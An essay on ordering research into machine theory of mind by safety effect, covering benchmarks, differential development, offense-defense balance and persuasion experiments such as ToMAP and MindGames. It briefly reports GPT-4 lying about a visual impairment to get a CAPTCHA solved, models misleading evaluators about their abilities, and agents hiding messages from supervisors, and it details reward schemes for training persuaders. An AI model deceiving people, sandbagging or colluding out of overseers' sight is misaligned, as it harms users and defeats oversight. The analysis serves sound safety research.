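# Choosing among research directions in machine social reasoning by their effect on safety

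## Theory of mind in machines and the idea of ordering research by risk

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, feel or intend, and to use this to predict or influence them. The term comes from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. Developmental psychologists then used the idea to study children, and in the last few years researchers have tested for theory of mind in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some also try to improve it in these models. Whoever funds that work has to choose carefully, because a machine can use the same skill to protect people or to exploit them.

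The standard test of theory of mind, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983, checks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. In its best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out, and somebody moves it to another while he is away. The child is then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. A child who names the first cupboard, rather than the one where the chocolate is now, has distinguished Maxi's belief from reality and used that belief to predict what he will do.

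A carer who infers that an old woman has forgotten taking her evening tablets can predict that she will take a second dose, and stop her. A man selling a flat learns that one of two bidders has dropped out, infers that the other has not heard, and holds his price. A fraudster infers that a pensioner does not know her bank has stopped phoning customers, and phones her pretending to be the bank. All three make the kind of inference tested in the Maxi task, about what another person does not know. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) considers what this ability would mean for keeping AI systems in line with human values, and mentions elderly care, financial negotiation and online scams.

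The carer, the seller and the fraudster may all go on to persuade. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, so the carer who explains that the tablets are already gone is persuading. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's reasoning, as when the fraudster adds that thieves will empty the account within ten minutes and there is no time to ring back. The seller's case is harder to classify, because his silence withholds a fact from the bidder but leaves the bidder's reasoning intact, and one could count that as manipulation or not.

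### How well current models do

The results from 2023 and 2024 are now dated, though people still quote them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes Kosinski's experiment, in which an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks so that no model could have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman showed in 2023 that such successes could be brittle. In one classic task, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, which removes the false belief, but GPT-3.5 did not account for the change.

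Frontier models now beat people on ordinary story tests. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on a psychological test for children, counts a story as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. When the text alone contained all the information, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93% of stories, GPT-5.4 solved 87%, and the human participants solved 76%. On the hardest stories, which concern what one character believes another wants, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 57% and people solved 25%. One experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that GPT-5 was nearly perfect on a false-belief task and did not show the "curse of knowledge", the human tendency to let what we know influence our guesses about what others know.

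The classic story tests and their answers are all over the internet, so they are probably in the training data, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Games avoid this problem. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play repeatedly against opponents that adapt to them. In a game where an employee decides whether to shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. At rock-paper-scissors, against opponents programmed to reason at three different depths, it did better than people. Playing these games is closer than answering story questions to what the seller and the fraudster do, because the player profits from the inference.

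Models still struggle with deeply nested beliefs, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that older tests had overstated this skill. In one benchmark, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions needed a separate piece of evidence for each layer. On the paper's new questions, which do need it, four frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% at one layer and 20% at four when they answered straight away, and about 60% at four with extended reasoning. People, who could not reread the stories, scored 7% at four. I don't find the models' difficulty with deep nesting very reassuring, because a fraudster's phone call needs only one layer.

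The ceiling offers little comfort, though, since the fraudster's phone call needs only one layer.

A different gap, between recognising a mental state and using it to predict behaviour, may matter more in practice. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested the two skills separately in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on recognition and 28.9% on prediction. Adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt raised prediction to 63.2%. The study tested only small open models, so the gap may be much narrower in frontier models. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) uses interactive evaluations to examine the separate question of whether better scores make an assistant more useful in live conversation.

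### What could go well and badly

Street sorts the effects of the ability into six areas, the first three concerning a single user and the rest groups.

| Area | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Goal specification | The system works out what a vague request is for | It misreads a complaint about a boss as an instruction to resign |
| Conversational adaptation | It pitches an explanation at what the listener already knows | It gives some users worse answers, flatters them or plants false beliefs |
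| Empathy and anthropomorphism | It gives better support in elderly care, education and counselling | Users disclose too much, grow dependent and credit the system with a mind |
| Collective alignment | It weighs effects on several people and settles conflicts between them | Some lose out because of feelings that the system inferred and nobody stated |
| Cooperation and competition | It helps groups work together | People without such an assistant lose negotiations; scammers gain a tool |
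| Moral judgement | It takes intentions into account, and can refuse a user who means harm | It reads intent into an act because the outcome was bad |

These are possibilities, and much of the evidence for them comes from humans and simulated agents. Street cites work on school bullying that found ringleaders had better theory of mind than their followers or victims. Street also cites simulations in which agents that modelled other minds more deeply won more in negotiation, with gains up to fifth-order theory of mind. Both findings support the view that theory of mind gives an advantage to whoever has it. Evidence about language models was thinner in 2024. Street's most striking case is GPT-4 telling a human worker that it had a visual impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

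*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) mostly covers safety risks, though it also mentions a benefit for social science, better simulations of human behaviour. The risks it lists for users are privacy invasion and social engineering, deception, and misplaced trust in a system that seems human. For settings where several AI systems interact, it lists the risks that one system exploits another, that conflicts escalate, and that agents collude by hiding messages from the people supervising them.

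Of the risks Nguyen lists, privacy has the strongest support. Nguyen cites one study in which models inferred an author's age, gender, education and social status from text even after anonymisation, and another in which such inferences grew more accurate as a conversation went on. The claim that better theory of mind would extend this to beliefs and weaknesses is still conjecture. Much of the list depends on similar conjecture. The cited studies show models deceiving or colluding, and Nguyen argues that better theory of mind would make this worse. That is plausible, but few of the studies varied theory of mind and measured the harm.

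### Capability and propensity

The carer and the fraudster have the same capability (what they can do) but different propensities (what they tend to do). Nearly all the scores above measure capability, so they are little help in predicting whether a model that notices a user's false belief will correct it or exploit it.

Capability scores can also understate what a model can do. The reminder that more than doubled Llama's score taught it nothing new about people, and extended reasoning tripled the four-layer average that You and colleagues reported. Nguyen raises the worse possibility that a model could mislead its evaluators about its abilities. Researchers have caught models doing this, and a model that understands its evaluator's expectations well would be better able to do it.

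Propensity has a different weakness in that other people can change it. Street notes that the cost of fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on new examples, is falling fast for powerful open models. A company can train its assistant not to exploit users' false beliefs, but a fraudster who downloads an open model can use fine-tuning to remove the same restraint while keeping the capability.

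### Five kinds of research

The research at issue falls into five kinds.

- General theory-of-mind training improves a model's skill at inferring and using mental states, whatever the purpose. Saxena and colleagues supply a small example: before each test question they briefly trained a few added parameters on an answered question from the same family of scenarios, which by itself raised Llama's prediction score from 28.9% to 37.1%.
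- Manipulation recognition produces datasets and classifiers that flag manipulation in a conversation.
- Norm recognition tests or teaches what a community accepts in a given situation.
- Inference of harm to third parties concerns people whom an AI system's action affects but who take no part in the conversation. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) comes close to it. The framework simulates an episode between several characters, one with a hidden motive, and then tests whether an assistant can work out what really happened from a user's partial retelling.
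- Persuasion research measures, and sometimes builds, the ability to change minds. It has begun to move past talk: *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) concerns models that induce beliefs by planning and acting.

Research directions in machine social reasoning overlap. A classifier that recognises manipulation needs some model of what the target believes, so building one may require some general theory-of-mind training.

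### Differential development

Differential development means advancing risk-reducing research ahead of risk-increasing research, so that protections exist before they are needed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea, under the name "differential technological development", in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He argued that bans have limits because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, but that people can still influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. The order matters because a technology is extremely hard to withdraw once many people have it. Defences against self-replicating nanomachines should therefore come before the machines spread, and vaccines and sensors before biological weapons.

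Bostrom's premise fits social reasoning well, since an assistant that understands its customers is worth money. He also calls developments that help offence and defence *equally* "neutral" from a security standpoint, with an exception for those in responsible hands. A dual-use result, one that serves both protective and harmful uses, need not be neutral in this sense, because it may help one side far more than the other.

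Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea for governments, philanthropic funders and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022). The early abstract proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation, while the later one is slightly more modest and offers "one lens" among others. *Science and Public Policy* published the paper in July 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Their leading precedent is low-emission energy, which governments and firms pushed forward so that it could displace fossil fuels. The approach requires foresight about a technology's effects and some power over its timing, and they conclude that both are sometimes available. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, has its own version of the idea.

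They name three kinds of risk-reducing technology, which one of them defines more fully in a separate chapter, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*.

A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture modifies a power station. In social reasoning, this could be training that makes a sales assistant correct a customer's false belief when it detects one. A defensive technology lowers the risk without changing the risky technology, such as a program on the pensioner's phone that recognises the false bank call and warns her. A substitute technology delivers the same benefit with less risk. For example, given Street's vague request, "Help me file my tax return", the assistant could ask whether the user wants an adviser, a form or an explanation instead of building a model of the user's mind.

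Sandberg's own example of a defensive technology is the seat belt, which is part of the car, so the line between safety and defence is looser than the definitions suggest. The distinction is still worth keeping clear for social reasoning, because a safety technology works only if whoever runs the model wants it there, whereas a defensive technology such as the phone warning works even against a fraudster who doesn't want it.

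Sandberg prefers speeding up protective projects to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because one willing funder is enough for a protective project, even if the others misjudge its value. When many actors could each release something harmful, a single misjudgement is enough for the release to happen. A funder who turns down a persuasion project therefore can't be sure that nobody else will pay for it.

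The weak point of ordering research by risk is that it requires predicting the effects of research. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to shape surfaces that do not reflect radar. The censors saw no military use for his work and let him publish it, and American engineers later drew on it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg expects prediction to work best for protective technologies that act directly on a problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies, which have many, mixed effects. A scam warning acts directly on a problem, but general theory-of-mind training looks much more like a general-purpose technology, so a funder's forecasts about it deserve the least trust.

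## Setting out the comparison: what a project brings forward, and for whom

A funder who orders research by risk has to forecast how much sooner each project will help people protect others and how much sooner it will help somebody exploit them. Suppose a university group wants money to collect recordings of scam calls, label what the caller is trying to make the victim believe at each moment, and train a classifier that could run on a pensioner's phone. The labelled recordings would also make a good manual for fraudsters, and how much that matters depends on facts about banks, phone companies and criminals that the proposal may not mention.

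### Seven questions to ask of any project

1. What would happen without it? If a phone company is about to launch the same classifier, the grant buys a few weeks. Comparing the world with the project to the world without it is called counterfactual reasoning.
2. Who can use the result first? A bank may take a year to approve new software, and a fraudster may take an evening.
3. Can its output serve as a training target for harm? A training target is a score that developers train a model, or select its outputs, to raise or lower. Anyone who has a classifier that scores calls for manipulation can generate a thousand scripts and keep the ones that score lowest.
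4. Does it measure propensity or only ability? A test may show that a model can spot a pensioner's false belief. An overseer (a person or system that checks what an AI system or its user is doing and can act on it) also needs to know whether the model tends to exploit such beliefs.
5. Does it merely track general capability? Capability correlation is how closely models' scores on a safety benchmark follow their scores on general ability tests. If they follow closely, the next large model will probably score higher whether or not anyone funds the work.
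6. Whose interests does it model? An assistant working for the man selling his flat may model the bidder in great detail, purely to get a better price out of her. It may have no model at all of the tenant who will have to move out.
7. What does the team have to release? The scam-call group could give its classifier to three banks and never publish the recordings.

The answers about what would happen anyway and who gets there first determine how many months each side gains. The questions about training targets, propensity, general capability and interests serve mainly to correct those estimates, because each covers a common reason for them to be too optimistic. The question about release comes last because a funder can still change the release plan after answering the others.

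### Counting the months

The months can go into a simple formula. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the values in it.

net value = b × (months protective use comes forward) − h × (months harmful use comes forward)

Here b is the good done by one extra month of protective use, and h is the harm done by one extra month of harmful use. A project brings a use forward if the use starts earlier than it would have without the project. If banks would have had the classifier in January 2028 and the grant lets them have it in July 2027, the grant brings protective use forward by six months.

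If b = 2 and h = 5, a month of early fraud does 2.5 times as much harm as a month of early protection does good. If the scam-call project gives the banks six months and the fraudsters one, its net value is 2 × 6 − 5 × 1 = +7. If the fraudsters gain three months instead, its net value is 12 − 15 = −3. The project breaks even when the banks gain h/b = 2.5 times as many months as the fraudsters.

A fairly small error in an estimate can turn a project from beneficial to harmful. If a project gives six months of protection, it breaks even when fraudsters gain 2.4 months, so a funder who estimates one month and is seven weeks too low has approved a harmful project. Considering only the most likely outcome can also mislead. Suppose there is a 70% chance that fraudsters gain one month and a 30% chance that somebody leaks the recordings and they gain five. The likely case is worth +7 and the leak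 is worth 12 − 25 = −13, so the risk of a leak reduces the project's average value from +7 to 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 13 = +1.

The formula also leaves out how the two dates interact. A warning that reaches phones before fraudsters get the better scripts protects people during the worst period, while the same warning six months later mostly helps them after they have lost their savings. Using the same value of b for every month doesn't capture this difference. A funder who knows roughly when the scripts will arrive could use a higher b for the months just before that date, though this is only worth doing if the date estimates are reasonably accurate.

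### Why attackers often gain more months

A fraudster can start using a new technique on the day it appears, without testing it for safety or worrying about being sued if it works badly. A bank has to test its classifier, get legal approval and persuade customers to install it. The speed of a defence depends heavily on whether someone can impose it centrally, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders. Software is easy to fix this way, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every machine over the internet. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building.

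Weaknesses in social habits, like those in locks, are harder to fix than those in software. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software patch cannot change.

Attackers also get more tries. A fraudster who rings ten thousand pensioners does well if twenty believe him, whereas a warning system has to work on every call. If he has a copy of the classifier, he can practise on it before he rings anyone. Suppose each script has an independent 1% chance of getting past it. He then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works if he tries a hundred scripts, and a 95% chance if he tries three hundred. Real scripts resemble each other, so these figures are rough, but something similar has happened with fake news. In 2019 a University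 of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes disinformation, to help researchers study and detect it. When the team removed the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many such articles.

Errors hurt the pensioner more than the fraudster, who loses only a minute on a failed call. Each false alarm makes her trust the warning less, and false alarms are frequent because most calls are honest. Suppose one call in a thousand is a scam, and the classifier catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls. Out of a thousand calls it will flag about eleven, and ten of those will be honest calls from people like her daughter or the surgery, so she will soon stop reading the warnings. Shevlane and Dafoe also raise the problem of false alarms, along with the cost of the computing and the surveillance needed to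 listen to everyone's calls.

Defenders do better when a few organisations can act for everybody. A bank can hold every large payment to a new account for a day, so a pensioner doesn't need to install anything or judge a warning correctly. But when a protective project depends on thousands of individuals changing their habits, it will usually yield fewer protective months than the applicants hope.

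### What publication does to the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during the debate over GPT-2, a language model. OpenAI had held back its larger versions in February 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where researchers tend to publish software flaws after giving the maker a chance to fix them. This often improves security, since fixes are easy to make and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think both conditions are less likely to hold in AI. They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

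Their paper relies on comparisons between fields, not measurements, and deals only with deliberate misuse. It also sets aside the ordinary benefits of open science, so a funder could accept all of it and still decide to publish. It does provide a way to work out who gains from a publication. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it.

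The scam-call project would give little help to a state intelligence service with its own researchers, which could collect its own recordings, or to a lone caller who can't use software. The gains go mainly to fraud gangs that employ a programmer or two. The same reasoning is less encouraging for the applicants when applied to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders are sometimes very large technology companies, which are the most likely to discover the insight for themselves. If a phone company already has a better dataset than the university, publication brings protection forward very little, except perhaps for small banks and charities.

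It also matters whether knowledge transfers between harmful and protective uses. Knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing it would help only the people who want bombs. Protective knowledge can also help attackers, because the design of a detector teaches people how to avoid it. A project on what makes a scam call convincing probably falls between these cases. It would help a bank train its staff, but it would help a gang train its callers at least as much.

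Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers choose how much to release, because each part of a project helps different people. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it. Code helps less skilled people, because skilled people can rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Some of this has dated since 2020. A gang can now ask a coding model to turn a published method into a working program, so holding back the code probably delays the gang less than it used to. Holding back the recordings still causes a delay, because a coding model can't supply recordings it has never had. A team can also put extra work into defense, for instance by publishing advice for banks in full while sharing the classifier only with banks that apply for it.

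### Can anyone predict the effects?

All of this assumes that someone can estimate how many months sooner a project will bring a result. Informed people can get this badly wrong, as the censors did when they let Ufimtsev publish his radar work. Research on how to judge research has grown a lot since then, mainly because AI companies want models to do the judging.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60%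 of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts and 50% for guessing. The uncertainty on each model's score is about ten points either way, so even the best model was only just better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, so skill at other tasks didn't seem to carry over.

A funder probably has more to learn from the human results, which suggest that experts can agree about clear cases but that most cases aren't clear. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. The 77% comes from an even more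 selective set, because Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a wide gap in scores.

The experts would probably have done better with more time. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the published schedule. The same reader objected that the models used little computation and apparently couldn't search the web. Even perfect agreement among the experts wouldn't show that they were right, because they were scoring the quality of proposals that nobody has carried out. Forecasting misuse is likely to be harder still, since most safety researchers know much more about experiments than about fraud gangs.

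Models have had some success at forecasting results that an experiment can settle. *rTaste* (2026) gave agents a recent paper on language processing with its code, and had them propose five cheap experiments and forecast the results. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment they then chose was better than the one they had written down first. Estimating whether a fraud gang will gain one month or three from a dataset is much more like assessing the proposals in *TASTE* than forecasting the result of a scored experiment, so a funder shouldn't leave that estimate to a model yet.

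A funder might still use models to sort a large pile of applications, but two further studies suggest how that could skew the choice. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models proposed much the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them, the ideas that no human paper shared did worst. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) built 80 choices between possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers. Where models departed from the authors' choices, they often leaned towards scaling and generalisation. If that carries over to social reasoning, a model that sorts applications would tend to favour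 general theory-of-mind training over a narrow scam warning, even though the narrow project is easier to judge safe.

A funder rarely needs exact months and often needs only the sign of the result. Suppose the scam-call group gives its classifier only to banks and publishes nothing else, and reviewers think this brings protection forward by three to nine months and fraud by at most one. The worst combination is 2 × 3 − 5 × 1 = +1, so the project looks worth funding even though nobody knows the exact months. For general theory-of-mind training, honest reviewers might say one to twelve months on each side. The result then runs from −58 to +19, so they don't know whether it is positive or negative. Reporting that range is more useful than choosing a midpoint, because it may lead the funder to pay for a small first stage or ask the applicants for something narrower. The results from Baig and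 colleagues also suggest a procedure in which reviewers estimate alone, discuss in pairs, then revise their estimates and state their confidence, and the funder treats the weakly confident estimates as missing.

### "It will arrive anyway"

Applicants whose work could help fraudsters often reply that somebody else will do it soon. This is sometimes true, and the formula already accounts for it, since a result that fraudsters would have had next month brings harmful use forward by a month at most. But the same reasoning also reduces how far the project brings protection forward. If others will soon produce everything in the project anyway, there is little reason to fund it. An applicant who claims that the harm is inevitable but the protection is not should explain the difference.

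Timing can matter even when a capability is certain to arrive, as Bostrom argued about technology in general. If the fraudsters get their new scripts a year later, banks have another year to prepare.

When people say a result would come "anyway", they also tend to mean that the most capable attackers will manage without help. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend considering wrongdoers as a whole. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may well have its own researchers, but a small gang doesn't. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the model was futile. They showed that people with their training could rebuild it, but people without that training got a copy because the two students published theirs.

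The harder problem is that several funders can each make this argument correctly. Suppose ten groups could each build the same persuasion tool. Each expects the other nine to build it, estimates that its own project adds almost no harmful months, and goes ahead. Fraudsters then get the tool perhaps a year sooner than if all ten had held back. Shevlane and Dafoe would therefore leave "someone else will publish" out of the decision and have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. Shevlane and Dafoe do count what attackers could discover for themselves, since no researcher controls that.

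This is in some tension with asking what would happen without the project, and a funder probably needs to ask both questions at different points. The field-wide question is the better guide to whether a kind of work should go ahead. If it should, asking what would happen without a particular project is the better guide to which grant to make, because paying a second group to build the same scam classifier wastes money however good the classifier is.

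### Self-serving labels

Once funders pay more for protective research, teams have a reason to describe any project as protective. A team that wants to build the most persuasive chatbot in the world can call it a study of the threat, and may even mean it. Grover's builders sincerely wanted to defend people against fake news, but the model they built can also be used to write it.

Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later published a language model in full, he said, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, that such models did carry dangers and that the dangers were a reason for openness. He may have changed his mind about the risk. But he kept the same conclusion after reversing his reason for it, and a funder who sees this in an application should be suspicious. Shevlane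 and Dafoe are also wary of stock phrases such as "let users decide for themselves", which only make sense if users can do something useful once they have decided.

The best protection against this is to ask for things that applicants can't supply just by choosing their words. Anyone can write "This will help banks." A letter from a bank committing to test the classifier by a particular month is harder to get, and a missing letter is some evidence about the protective months. Someone with no stake in the grant, ideally someone who has worked on fraud, should estimate the harmful months. The funder can also keep the estimates and check them a few years later, when it will be fairly obvious whether the banks ever installed anything.

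Funders can easily fool themselves too, because whoever does the sum also chooses b and h. The project that gives banks six months and fraudsters three is worth −3 if h = 5 but +6 if h = 2. A funder who wants the numbers to constrain the decision should fix b and h before reading any applications, and use the same values for every project, including the ones it likes.

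## Who gains more from mental-state modelling: persuaders or overseers

A fraudster phoning a pensioner and a program monitoring the call to protect her both have to work out what someone else is thinking. The fraudster wants to know whether she believes he works for her bank, and the program has to work out what he is trying to make her believe. If better inference helped the program more than the fraudster, a funder could support general research on theory of mind without worrying much about misuse. Researchers have built systems for both persuasion and oversight, and in a few cases they measured how much the inference itself helped.

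### ToMAP: a persuader that tracks objections

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to argue for controversial claims. The opponent was another language model, which began by disagreeing, and each side spoke three times. One turn of training works like this:

1. The persuader lists objections. A prompt asks it why somebody might believe the opposite of its claim, and it keeps three answers. Han and colleagues call this step the counterclaim predictor. In an argument against having a US vice president, one objection was that somebody must be ready to take over if the president dies.
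2. A separate small classifier, the attitude predictor, reads the conversation and estimates how far the opponent agrees with each objection. In the same argument it put agreement at 7 out of 8 for the point about succession and 4 out of 8 for a point about tie-breaking votes in the Senate. The persuader sees these numbers in its prompt, so it knows which objection the opponent holds only weakly.
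3. The persuader makes its argument and the opponent replies.
4. The training program asks the opponent to rate its agreement with the claim, and separately with the claim's opposite, from 0 to 4. It combines the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

   S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

5. The persuader earns a reward equal to the rise in S divided by the room S had left to rise. Moving an opponent from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33, while moving one from 0.75 to 1 earns 0.25/0.25, or 1. If S falls, the persuader loses the fall divided by the earlier score.

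Reinforcement learning then adjusts the persuader towards outputs that earned high rewards. In the best-known result, a model with only 3 billion parameters moved its opponents 17.48 points on a 100-point scale, 39.4% further than GPT-4o, which moved them 12.54 points.

The comparison with GPT-4o mixes the effect of the mental-state modules with the effect of training, because GPT-4o had neither the modules nor any training for the task. To isolate the modules, we can compare against the same small models that Han and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without them. On Qwen2.5, plain reinforcement learning raised the average shift from 11.76 to 14.60 points, and adding the modules raised it to 17.48. On Llama 3.2, plain reinforcement learning raised it from 12.37 to 21.76, and adding the modules raised it to 24.35. The modules therefore added 2.88 points (20%) on Qwen2.5 and 2.59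 points (12%) on Llama 3.2. The paper gives a relative gain of 26%, which these averages don't reproduce. The Llama model trained without the modules was already 74% ahead of GPT-4o, so the modules weren't needed to beat it.

The modules also failed to help in 5 of the 18 combinations of base model, opponent and set of topics. All five failures came against opponents the persuader had not trained against, four of them against Llama 3.1. The attitude predictor had learned from conversations with the training opponent, so part of what it learned was probably specific to that model.

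A persuader with a counterclaim predictor but no attitude predictor did worse than plain reinforcement learning on all three sets of topics. Results improved only when the persuader also had an estimate of what its opponent thought. The estimate didn't have to be very accurate. The attitude predictor chose the right one of five ratings 60% of the time, yet giving the persuader the opponent's true ratings produced nearly the same results. This suggests that a fraudster who roughly knows what worries a pensioner may not gain much from knowing it more precisely.

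Two details make the modules look more worrying than the averages do. In ten-turn conversations, the persuader with modules finished 10.64 points ahead of plain reinforcement learning, which had stopped improving. This matters because some frauds go on for weeks. Training also took only about 22 hours on five ordinary workstation graphics cards, at 200 steps of about 400 seconds each.

But all the opponents were language models. Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 of the conversations and guess the opponent's final attitude, and the guesses matched the opponent's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that people can tell when a model has changed its stated view, but not whether the same arguments would change a person's view.

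A newer method rewards a persuader for shifting its target's beliefs in its favour. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model to persuade a simulated person with a hidden psychological profile, for example someone who resists any kind of pressure. After each reply, the training program privately asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it now felt more open to the proposal. The program read the probability of each answer directly from the model simulating the person, and rewarded the persuader for any favourable change. On 120 new scenarios, the persuader won full acceptance in 52.5%, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without these rewards.

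That is a much bigger gain than the ToMAP modules gave, though the two scales differ. It also depends on access to the target's internal probabilities, which nobody has for a real person. A fraudster would have to train on simulated victims and hope that the skill carried over to real ones. Liu and colleagues found that it did carry over to simulated people run by models not used in the persuader's training.

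### MindGames: persuading people without modelling them

Experiments with human targets make theory of mind look less important to persuaders. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a game, MindGames, to test whether a model can use another's beliefs and desires to plan what to say. They call this ability planning theory of mind, as distinct from predicting what a character in a story will do.

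The persuader and the target discuss three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects. The target doesn't know four of them and has its own likes and dislikes. If the persuader wants proposal A and the target currently prefers C, the persuader has to reveal that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C makes AI less safe, which it dislikes. It also has to keep quiet about the other two effects the target doesn't know, because learning how good proposal B is would lead the target to choose B.

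Revealing facts at random rarely works. For a persuader that reveals n facts, drawn at random with repeats, the chance of winning is:

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

Here (7/9)^n is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of mentioning both useful facts, given that the harmful ones are avoided. The chance of doing both is highest, at 7.5%, when n is 6.

In one persuasion game, the persuader either saw what the target knew and wanted (the "revealed" condition) or had to find out by asking (the "hidden" condition). The target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and changed its mind only if new facts made another proposal better for it. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but did no better than chance in hidden ones. The 124 human persuaders won 22% of revealed games and 29% of hidden ones.

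In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's later model o3 and then replaced the bot with people. In the second experiment, the human targets played a role with assigned likes and dislikes. In the third, they had their own likes and dislikes, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Target | Games per cell | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
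|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | about 200 | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 35–62 | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 18–57 | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

In hidden games against the bot, o3 revealed too many facts. It revealed 5.3 per game after asking 4.7 questions, whereas people revealed 2.5 after asking 6.1. When the targets were people, o3 again revealed a lot and asked even less, about one question in every two hidden games, but it still persuaded roughly half of them.

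To see why o3 persuaded people, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3's messages persuaded the people who read them 51% of the time but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. So o3 rarely won by picking the right facts for its target. Its other methods may have included rhetoric, a large volume of information and attempts to change what people cared about.

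Some of those wins may have been harmless. In 19% of games in the second experiment, across both kinds of persuader, the human targets got a better outcome than the bot would have chosen, and they never got a worse one. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, while a person could agree to the one the persuader wanted.

The human experiments are also small. o3 clearly beat the human persuaders only in revealed games, and its 94% win rate comes from 17 wins in 18 games. The analysis excluded games in which the target's first choice didn't match their stated preferences, which left 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. In the third, o3's benefit from seeing the target's mental state was no longer significant under a looser version of this rule. o3 also dates from April 2025, so its 6% against the bot is a poor guide to what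 current models can do.

o3 did not need to model people's minds to persuade them. If that holds for newer models, funding research that improves mental-state modelling will help persuaders less than it might seem. The exception would be wary targets who, like the bot, volunteer nothing and check each claim. Moore and colleagues suspect that tailoring matters more with such people, whom fraudsters currently fail to deceive.

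### What overseers have gained

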